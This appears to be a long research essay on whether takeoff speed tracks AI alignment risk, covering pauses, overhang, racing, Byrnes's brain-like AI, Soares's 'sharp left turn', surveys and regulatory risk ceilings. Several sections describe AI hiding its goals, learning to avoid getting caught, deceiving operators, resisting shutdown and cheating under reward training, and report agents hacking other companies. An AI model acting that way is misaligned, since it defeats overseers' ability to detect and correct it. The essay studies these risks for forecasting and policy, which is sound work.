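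Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even when every AI does what its developers intend, so the loss of control need not result from misalignment. Losing control would raise alignment risk indirectly, because people with less influence over governments and companies would find it harder to make them correct a misaligned AI.

### Pauses that backfire

A deliberate pause lengthens takeoff if it comes after takeoff has begun, but it can also change who develops AI and how. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three kinds of pause.

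| Kind of pause | Advantages | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | Needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up | In a close race, it may be too short to help |
| A government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer | Work may move abroad or into military projects with less oversight and less competent alignment work |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | With good verification, can cover military projects too | Some countries may cheat, and strict enforcement could lead towards a totalitarian system |

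If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. People may also take later warnings less seriously if nobody acts on campaigners' calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows.

Another danger is an overhang, which builds up when chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and lets developers make a large jump when the pause ends. If a developer's available compute doubles every six months, the developer will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. The pause adds two years to the takeoff, but the developer might then skip several precursor systems that researchers would otherwise have studied. A forecaster who looked only at duration would count this as an improvement. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting how fast training runs grow after the pause.

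Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. That would be a serious loss to people who hoped to benefit from superintelligence, but an effective ban would prevent most of the alignment risk. A pause raises alignment risk if it causes an overhang or moves development to less careful people, and researchers learn too little in the meantime to compensate. Some advocates of delay are trying to work out the details in advance. In a Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo discussed one such plan, AI 2040, and why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

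### The case for starting takeoff sooner

Overhang is part of an argument that developers should reach AGI soon so that the takeoff can be slow. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Sam Altman added that many people there thought the safest combination was short timelines (AGI arriving soon) and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning in more detail, though its authors don't fully accept it.

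They grant that a later takeoff of the same length would be safer still, since researchers would also have more time beforehand. But they argue that a later takeoff probably wouldn't be as slow, because more computing power might be available for a sudden jump and more developers would have to agree before anyone could slow down. They assume that today's leading developers are few, Western and unusually cautious, and that these developers need so much compute that everyone can see who they are.

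Some of these assumptions now look doubtful. Jedlička says China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. There are still only a few leading American companies, but competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone, however concerned they are about safety.

The argument also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving during the pause while algorithms advanced less. The pause would then be a net loss if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the three lost months worth 30 present months. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it would be lower if people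 had to do most of the research themselves.

A further objection is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. They could start the takeoff earlier and still get a fast one. One commenter compared two possible worlds and guessed the chance of survival in each.

| World | If companies accelerate | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
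| Overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |

If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives a 25% chance of survival and restraint gives 3%. Acceleration remains better as long as the second world is more than about 2% likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration would raise the chance of survival in the second world from 5% to 50%. If it raised that chance only to 6%, the two policies would be equally good when the worlds were equally likely.

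### Expecting a slow takeoff

Belief in a slow takeoff can be dangerous even if a slow takeoff is safer. Suppose a company has built an AI much more capable than any before it, and critics warn that the AI may be hiding its goals. The company deploys it anyway, arguing that progress has always been continuous and nobody has yet seen a mild version of this failure, so any problems will be small and easy to fix. The company may be right that progress will be smooth, but an AI that hid its goals well would have produced no mild failures for anyone to notice.

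Even a small risk adds up over repeated deployments. If each deployed AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned AI in ten would cause a catastrophe instead of a mild failure, each deployment carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Over ten deployments with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%.

Expectations about continuity influence what developers release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company at first withheld its early language model GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and believes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn from each release. It still warns against assuming that current training will produce aligned AI, and says it may restrict or withhold riskier systems.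 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, Fortune (2025) reports.

Politicians can draw reassurance from slow progress too. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he pointed to five American companies competing at the frontier, but acknowledged that this could change. His statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), treated the similar performance of leading models as evidence against a rapid takeoff. That similarity was reasonable evidence that no company had pulled far ahead, but little evidence about whether any of the models was aligned. Sacks also made the statement fifteen months before METR reported Anthropic's acceleration.

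An example with illustrative risks shows how expectations can make a slow takeoff look more dangerous than it is.

| Takeoff | Risk if developers are cautious | Risk if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 50% |
| Long | 15% | 30% |

The long takeoff is safer at either level of caution. But if developers forecast the length correctly and are cautious only when they expect a short takeoff, the short one has a 25% risk and the long one 30%. Developers could avoid this reversal by being equally cautious in both cases. Expecting a short takeoff could also make them less cautious, since a company or government may race to win it.

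### Misuse, war and concentrated power

Some of the danger in a long takeoff is unrelated to misalignment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that AI just short of AGI could help people make new bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones or raise the stakes between countries enough to trigger a major war. A longer takeoff could leave the world exposed to these dangers for longer, even if every AI did exactly what its users wanted. Concentration of power, however, may be a bigger problem in a fast takeoff, where Davidson expects larger leads.

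Suppose a longer takeoff lowers alignment risk from 30% to 20% but raises the risk of a catastrophe from misuse or war from 5% to 17%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34% in both cases. Takeoff duration would then be a useful proxy for alignment risk, but not for the total danger from AI.

These risks also affect one another. A country at war might deploy AI that it would otherwise have tested for another year, and a misaligned system could then cause the catastrophe. That would count towards alignment risk, although the war helped cause it.

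## Could a fast takeoff be a sign of hard alignment without causing it?

A forecaster can use takeoff duration as evidence of alignment risk, and a government can try to reduce that risk by slowing takeoff down. A fast takeoff could be good evidence of risk even if slowing it down would do little to make people safer. Similarly, patients who arrive at hospital by ambulance are more likely to die than people who walk in, because they tend to be more seriously ill, but sending them by taxi instead wouldn't improve their chances.

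A fast takeoff could be a sign of hard alignment without causing it if something else both speeds up AI progress and makes alignment harder. Forecasters would then be right to worry about a fast takeoff, but slowing it might do little to reduce the risk.

### Two kinds of world

Suppose developers are equally likely to reach advanced AI by a new learning method or by present methods. With the new method, there is an 80% chance that takeoff is fast and a 60% chance of catastrophe. With present methods, both chances are 20%. Once the method is fixed, speed has no effect on the outcome. Out of 100 such worlds, we would expect the following:

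| Method | Takeoff | Worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Fast | 40 | 24 |
| New | Slow | 10 | 6 |
| Present | Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Present | Slow | 40 | 8 |

Catastrophe follows 26 of the 50 fast takeoffs (52%) and 14 of the 50 slow ones (28%). A forecaster who learns only that takeoff will be fast should therefore raise the probability of catastrophe from 40% to 52%.

Now suppose governments slow down a takeoff that would have been fast. There is still an 80% chance that developers are using the new method, so the risk stays at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% rather than falling to 28%. If governments stretched every takeoff to ten years, catastrophe would follow 40% of them, and a long takeoff would no longer be evidence of lower risk.

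Speed probably has some effect. Suppose instead that a slow takeoff has a quarter less risk than a fast one with the same method, so its risk is 45% with the new method and 15% with present methods. Catastrophe then follows 52% of fast takeoffs and 21% of slow ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. Slowing a fast takeoff would lower its risk to 39%, a fall of 13 points. The other 18 points arise because fast takeoffs more often involve the new method. Slowing down would be well worth it, but someone who only compared fast takeoffs with slow ones would expect more than twice the actual benefit.

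These also differ from worlds where no effort can change the outcome. Research might greatly reduce the 60% risk from the new method, for example if people did that research before takeoff began.

### A new learning method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, proposes a common cause of fast takeoff and hard alignment. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) He doesn't expect large language models to lead to superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a different learning method, closer to the human brain's. This method would suddenly allow AI to do much more with much less compute, and would also make alignment much harder.

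Byrnes's argument for sudden capability starts with the brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet worked out. He guesses that developers who understood it could train human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics chip. Going from the first results that looked at all like AGI to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. He expects this to take between zero and two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run.

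The gap would be so short because the new method wouldn't rely on imitation. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but it is less clear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding without that help, so by the time it did anything impressive, its developers would have solved most of the problem. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more.

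*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the lack of imitation also makes alignment harder. When a language model does something clever, it does so mainly because a person would do something similar, and it picks up human habits of decency along with human skills. Byrnes illustrates the role of imitation with made-up figures for the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 1 in 10^50 before training, 0.1% after the model has learned to imitate text, and 30% after all its later training. By those figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

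A brain-like AI would get its behaviour from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. It would learn facts about people without acquiring their values. In one of Byrnes's examples, an observer with no social instincts sees a man, Ahmed, queueing for ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream but feels no urge to fit in with the queue or to care about Ahmed. An AI like this could understand people very well and still treat them as resources to exploit.

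Developers could penalise bad behaviour only when they noticed it, so the AI might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. It would also keep learning while in use, and its goals could change as it discovered new options, so six months after its developers had tested and trusted it, it might no longer have the same goals.

If Byrnes is right, a fast takeoff is a bad sign mainly because of the kind of AI it involves. It would also be very hard to slow, because tens of thousands of people or groups could train such an AI once they knew how. Byrnes thinks a single group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could stretch the takeoff by months at best. Those extra months wouldn't give the AI the human habits that language models get from imitation.

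A reward function, the code that decides what the AI finds rewarding, might help if it makes the AI care about people. Byrnes thinks people could write one, because the human genome seems to build compassion into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. But he wants researchers to work this out before the new method looks relevant to AGI. An extra year before takeoff could therefore lower the risk without changing the takeoff's duration.

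In this account, a fast takeoff does some harm itself because it leaves society little time to prepare. But a slower takeoff might not make AI much more useful for alignment, because Byrnes expects that any brain-like AI good enough to help with alignment research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence.

His takeoff starts when the new method first looks relevant, which might be years after the Automated Coder. Suppose language models automate coding in 2027 but never become Top-expert-dominating AI, and a new method reaches that level in 2035 after a few months of rapid progress. Takeoff measured from the Automated Coder lasts eight years, which might reassure a forecaster. But the warning sign is the sudden jump at the end, which total duration doesn't reveal.

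### Abrupt generalisation

A common cause needn't involve a new method. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that an AI will at some point start to work well far outside its training, and could master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time, because the good behaviour it learned in training was shallow. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

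Soares thinks capability generalises better than alignment because many tasks teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately. Nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones developers intended, since it can reason equally well in pursuit of many different goals. Most of those goals also give it a reason to avoid shutdown, so better reasoning works against any training to accept it.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this produced hunger and a sex drive. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept those desires and invented contraception, rather than making it their goal to have as many descendants as possible.

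Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI in video games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, let its operators remove it from a game, and answer moral questions correctly, so OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise. It still reasons accurately in new situations, but it no longer accepts being shut down, and it deceives its operators when that is useful.

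In this account, alignment fails when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Reaching that level in three years instead of one wouldn't prevent the failure by itself, but researchers could use the extra time to look for a solution. Soares compares the problem to mastering a new scientific field, which humanity has done many times, and doesn't think it is unusually difficult. He was pessimistic in 2022 because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hardest parts. If that continued, a longer takeoff would help less than one might expect from the amount of alignment research.

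Critics have mostly attacked the analogy with evolution. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* discusses an objection by Quintin Pope, who argues that human abilities took off because people could pass on far more ideas than other animals could. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Byrnes replies that progress also depends on judging which ideas make sense and building on them indefinitely, so an AI that gained those abilities could still go far beyond human knowledge.

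A commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI couldn't become a superhuman scientist well before it became good at pursuing goals of its own. If it could, its capabilities might jump while it stayed aligned, and people could use it to work on the remaining problems. A fast takeoff would then be much weaker evidence that alignment was hard.

### Competition

Competition could also make takeoff faster and more dangerous. A company afraid of losing its lead may put more compute into capability research, cut short its tests, or release a model with known faults. If fast takeoffs tend to happen in close races, some of the danger people attribute to speed will come from carelessness.

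In Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies go from the Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months as given and adjusted the strength of competition to match it, so the model doesn't independently explain why racing companies would go at that speed.

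In this comparison, competition raises the risk only by raising speed, because each company spends 5% of its compute on safety research whether or not it races. In reality, competition may make companies both faster and less careful. A speed limit would then remove only part of the danger, since companies could still save money by skimping on tests.

Governments can also address carelessness directly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% of compute, the companies respond by putting more compute into capability research too. By Gan's equations, this shortens the takeoff to about 16 months, but the risk falls from 75% to 54%, so a forecaster who looked only at duration would think the risk had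 gone up.

### If present methods continue

Byrnes's common cause requires a new learning method, and most people in the field don't expect one to matter so much. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of those working on AI safety thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence.

Even if a better method exists, the first version of it will probably be weak. Developers could combine it with language models, or let it learn partly by imitation, and run it in the huge data centres they already have. It might then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. That could still be a fast takeoff, but researchers would have precursor systems to study. The evolution of the brain gives some support to this view, since it happened in small steps that were mostly useful in themselves. However, copying a finished design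 may not produce useful intermediate versions. The inventors of the steam engine started with cruder engines that worked, but engineers who copied a finished one part by part might have nothing that ran until they added the last part.

Past progress in language models also gives some reason to doubt that one person with a gaming chip could overtake the leading companies. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and found that these could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold, which leaves a factor of more than 220 to explain. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most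 of the improvement to innovations that help more as developers use more compute.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the usual story of many algorithmic improvements adding up over years is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. This is a reasonable reply, but it also means the record of language models can't support his own forecast much.

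The dispute also affects which policies could slow a takeoff. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on compute. Limiting compute is promising if AI continues to need enormous data centres, but it would do little to stop people from training Byrnes's brain-like AI.

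Present methods could also produce a fast takeoff. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering. Suppose present methods have a 60% chance of producing a fast takeoff instead of 20%, and the rest of the two-worlds example stays the same. Catastrophe would then follow 43% of fast takeoffs and 33% of slow ones. The gap falls from 24 points to less than 10 because a fast takeoff is now weaker evidence of the new method.

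A milder common cause might already affect language models. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding them for getting the right answer. Byrnes worries that this selects for success by any means, including lying and cheating, and gradually weakens the decent behaviour that models learned from human text. The same training might therefore both speed up progress and make alignment harder.

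But this trade-off could change. Byrnes expected developers to fix training tasks that mistakenly rewarded cheating, but wasn't sure how far better training could reduce the problem. The very capable GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, so greater capability doesn't always lead to more cheating, at least on familiar kinds of task.

### Observations that would favour each side

If a small team beat the leading language models with very little compute, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's account, especially if its AI had learned without imitating human text. If new methods improved gradually over several years and needed large data centres throughout, that would favour his critics. So would a language model that did something Byrnes thinks such models never will, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

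In 2025 Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and programming software, and wouldn't become autonomous researchers. Original research that a language model did largely by itself would count against that prediction, but how much would depend on the field.

Mathematics is a favourable case for language models because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Byrnes contrasts it with law, military strategy and running a business, where an AI must judge for itself whether an idea makes sense. Sustained original work by language models in those fields would be stronger evidence that present methods are enough.

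Soares's prediction is harder to test in time. Good answers from AI to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expects AI to improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or AI passing certain capability thresholds without such a turn. But he couldn't name those thresholds in advance, and he concedes that people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late.

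Researchers could still look for a trend across generations of AI. Soares's account becomes less likely if good behaviour carries over to more unfamiliar situations with each generation, and more likely if only skills do. Lindsey observes that alignment training often generalises poorly, which fits the account but doesn't establish that the problem is getting worse as models become more capable.

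Evidence about competition may be easier to collect. If companies shorten their safety tests whenever a rival is about to release a model, part of the danger in a fast takeoff comes from racing. However, Gray Swan measured vastly different cheating rates in models whose developers all face strong competition. Companies may therefore still have considerable freedom to train their models well under competition, even in a fast takeoff.

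## What should forecasters report besides duration?

If a forecaster reports only that takeoff will last 18 months, readers can't tell how long developers will have to study dangerous systems, or whether anyone will use the time for safety research. They also can't tell whether the speed is dangerous in itself or only a sign that alignment is hard. The table lists a few more figures that would help, with entries for Gan's 18-month scenario, whose numbers are illustrative.

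| What to report | What readers should ask | Entry for Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Which two capabilities mark the start and end, and does anyone slow down on purpose? | Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI, with no slowdown |
| Time near the dangerous level | How long will people have AI that could do irreversible damage while they can still correct it? | About 5 months with a hazard above 5% a month |
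| Share of effort going to safety | How much compute and labour will safety research get? | 5% of compute |
| Safety yield | How much does a month of research lower later hazard, and where does that estimate come from? | About 8%, chosen to match the AI Futures Project's judgments |
| Risk, conditional on speed and difficulty | How would the risk change if takeoff were slower, or alignment harder? | 75% at full speed, with no breakdown by difficulty |

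To estimate how long AI will stay near the dangerous level, a forecaster has to say which level is dangerous. One reasonable choice is the range of capability in which AI can already hide its goals but couldn't yet take over. If AI spends five months in that range, a correction that takes six months won't fit.

Outsiders know little about what share of their effort AI companies put into safety. IFP recommends that companies publish how they divide compute among tasks, how often people review AI's work on each kind of task, and how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones. US law requires companies to disclose very little of this. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to reveal that its agents had hacked other companies in July.

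Even with full disclosure, the share would be hard to measure, because most research probably improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then pay for it alone and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their best models.

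### A conditional table

A forecaster can combine speed and difficulty with the formula

risk at a given speed = sum over difficulty levels of (chance of that difficulty at that speed × risk at that speed and difficulty)

The following table is a made-up example. A short takeoff lasts less than two years from the Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI, and a long one lasts two years or more.

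| Alignment difficulty | Chance of this difficulty in a short takeoff | Risk if short | Chance of this difficulty in a long takeoff | Risk if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training is nearly enough | 20% | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| Present methods would work after several more years of research | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Success needs an idea that nobody has yet | 40% | 95% | 20% | 90% |
| Overall | 100% | 59% | 100% | 27% |

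The overall risk is 32 percentage points higher in a short takeoff. But as in the two-worlds example, slowing down a takeoff that would have been short wouldn't change the chances of each difficulty, so the risk would fall only to 45%. Of that 14-point reduction, 12 points come from the middle row. Slowing down would lower the risk by 30 points if governments knew that the middle row was correct, and by 5 points if they knew that the last row was correct.

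A forecaster who believed that speed makes no difference at any level of difficulty could also give 59% for a short takeoff, so a government can't use the headline figure alone to decide whether to slow down.

The levels of difficulty have to describe the work alignment needs, not whether it succeeds. If "hard" means that people fail, the risk in that row is 100% at any takeoff speed, and readers learn nothing from the table.

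### Speed as one factor among several

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an earlier attempt to show how speed combines with other causes of risk. The project's members drew a large diagram of the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk, building on one by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. They also wrote preliminary software that can assign probabilities to these hypotheses.

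According to *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, which explains part of the diagram, misaligned human-level AI occurs only if somebody builds human-level AI, people fail to align it beforehand, and they fail to correct it afterwards. Takeoff speed matters mainly for correction. Correction also depends on whether the AI allows it, whether the AI hides its misbehaviour, and whether AI can speed up safety research more than capability research. Speed also affects whether one project gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

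How much a slow takeoff reduces risk depends on how likely people are to align AI beforehand. Suppose attempts to correct a misaligned AI fail 60% of the time in a fast takeoff and 30% of the time in a slow one. If people have a 20% chance of aligning AI beforehand, the risk of ending up with misaligned AI is 48% in the fast takeoff and 24% in the slow one. If they have an 80% chance, the risks are 12% and 6%. The slow takeoff halves the risk in both cases, but it lowers it by 24 percentage points in the first and six in the second.

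The project's members acknowledged that their logic was more binary than they thought justified. They also left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where only some AIs are aligned.

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a plan to check that experts understand terms in the same way before asking them for probabilities. In the check, people sort cards with terms on them into groups and discuss their choices. When the team wrote the post, they had tried this only among themselves. Their caution seems right, since a probability of catastrophe "in a fast takeoff" means little if each expert has different milestones in mind.

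*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and that it causes a catastrophe even if it is aligned. Takeoff speed isn't one of them, but a forecaster could estimate each probability separately for a short and a long takeoff.

### What surveys have asked

Survey researchers have asked about speed, difficulty and risk, but often in separate questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

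This disagreement is weak evidence about alignment risk. Someone who thinks faster progress makes misalignment more dangerous might still prefer faster progress because it could bring new medicines sooner. The question also covers a fixed five years, which might not include any of the takeoff.

The same survey found that 57% of respondents considered the alignment problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance that it would be within 30 years. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. None of these answers shows how much more worried a respondent would be about a two-year takeoff than about a 30-year one. If respondents who expected a fast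 takeoff also gave higher risks, they might just be more pessimistic about AI in general.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reversed the condition by asking researchers to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was. To turn such answers into the risk from each scenario, we also need the overall risk of catastrophe and the probability of each scenario. Suppose the overall risk is 20%, and 60% of catastrophes follow a fast takeoff. If 60% of all takeoffs are fast, a fast takeoff has a 20% risk, the same as any other. If only 30% are fast, it has a 40% risk.

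METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the question in a pilot survey. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to consider several hypothetical results from tests of AI. For example, they asked how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. Matching top researchers on these tasks is a good condition for a forecast because evaluators can check whether it has happened.

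The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, is the closest thing to a survey of risk conditional on takeoff speed. For many questions, the institute had forecasters assume a particular scenario for AI progress, partly to identify how much risk rapid near-term progress adds.

Rapid near-term progress differs from a short interval between two milestones. A higher risk in a fast scenario could also reflect either less time for safety work or AI that is harder to align. To separate these two explanations, researchers could describe one set of AI systems and ask forecasters how the risk would change if each system arrived a year later. They could then repeat the question for each level of alignment difficulty.

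Results would still depend on who answered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn about it.

### Are years more objective than risks?

An obvious objection is that a risk of catastrophe is much more subjective than a number of years. Once AI has passed both milestones, anyone can compare the forecast duration with the actual one. But if somebody forecasts a 30% chance of catastrophe and none happens, we still don't know whether 30% was reasonable.

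Forecasters also disagree widely about the risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. The AI Impacts survey report mentions an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

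These are good reasons not to treat a risk estimate as a measurement. But forecasts of dates also depend on judgment and wording. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier with one wording of the question and 48 years earlier with another. People who build takeoff models also adjust their results by hand.

If forecasters report only a duration, such as "18 months", readers will still make their own subjective judgment of the risk, using assumptions that nobody else can examine. The MTAIR project's members called long-term forecasts of AI "extremely unreliable", but pointed out that anyone making a decision about AI relies on such probabilities, at least implicitly.

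Lohn proposes that forecasters report the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome, as well as a single probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. The one star you have seen supports a belief of 1/6, but the three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between these two figures is due to your ignorance of the unseen sides.

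A 25% risk of catastrophe could come from someone who finds 25% of the evidence in favour and 75% against, with no ignorance, or from someone with 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn thinks policymakers should know which of these they have been given. That would help them decide where to look for more evidence, but a government choosing whether to slow AI down would still need somebody's best guess, because the second person's evidence only puts the risk between 0.1% and 99.7%.

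Narrower questions might also help. Krys, a risk modeller who has run workshops with experts, finds that detailed questions about parts of a risk model work better than one broad question about the total. For takeoff, a forecaster could ask how long developers will take to notice a given fault, or how often a repair will still work in the next model. People can check the answers within months. But combining the answers compounds their errors. If a risk is the product of five estimates and each is 20% too high, the total is about two and a half times too high.

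### Letting outside assessors set the pace

The AI Futures Project's pacing proposals would base regulation on risk estimates. The project calls the pace of AI progress "an imperfect proxy for what we care about" and prefers its safety-case regime because that limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access to a company as its employees would estimate the risk it poses, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates, at roughly 1% a month per company in the project's example.

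The project admits that a risk of 1% a month is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be much worse. Yet the project thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to get the risk down even to 1% a month during an intelligence explosion.

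It also lists serious weaknesses. The policy needs competent assessors who can quantify the risk accurately, and METR's existing report on risk at AI companies doesn't quantify it. Companies would press assessors to find their AI safe. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, because bias in a judgment is hard to prove, whereas a limit on compute applies to every company equally. Companies might keep their risk low from month to month while neglecting alignment research that takes years to produce results. A badly run version could also displace rules that are harder to game.

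Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating, because a takeover may happen in many steps. An early threshold would be the point when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, and a late one would be the death of more than a billion people. The project prefers early thresholds because governments may be powerless by the time AI crosses a late one, but it expects early ones to be harder to agree on.

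Disagreement between assessors could be the biggest problem in practice. If three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is about 1.9%. The company would be over a 1% ceiling even though two of the three put its risk well below that. Whoever chose the assessors would largely decide which companies could continue. Still, the assessors would have to explain their figures, and the explanations could show a company which dangers to reduce first.

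IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draw up risk thresholds in advance, along with guidance on how much of a company's resources should go to safety. It doesn't think the current level of automation justifies enforcing them.

### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A government might want to cap the monthly hazard without letting a rival country catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that the government can guarantee both only if safety research is productive enough.

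In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final AI would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. Research therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, which requires a stock of safety knowledge of ln 57, or about 4.05. If companies put all their compute into safety research, this stock grows by at most 0.236 a month at Gan's fitted yield, so they need at least 17.2 months. The government allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and a 12-month delay. The lowest yield that could possibly be enough is therefore

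17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57 of the fitted value

Below that, no policy can meet both limits. By the same calculation, a stricter ceiling of exactly 1% a month per company would need at least 0.64 of the fitted value.

These minimums are optimistic because they leave no compute for building the AI. At 0.69 of the fitted yield, a government could meet both limits with the safest of Gan's 30-month takeoffs, in which companies do only safety research for a year, then give that research all the compute that development doesn't need. Compute grows during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. The risk of catastrophe is 8% in this case, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If half the early knowledge goes out of date as AI improves, this policy doesn't work even at the fitted yield.

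Nobody has measured the yield, so a government that promised today to respect both limits couldn't know whether it could keep that promise. If better evidence let the government rule out any yield below Gan's fitted value, customers would lose 4.1% of five years' service instead of 13% under the version of the policy that reduces service least.

A monthly ceiling doesn't ensure a low total risk either. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% in Gan's unregulated takeoff. The risk under Gan's policy is only 8% because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the takeoff. A forecaster or regulator who reports a monthly limit should therefore also report the cumulative risk.

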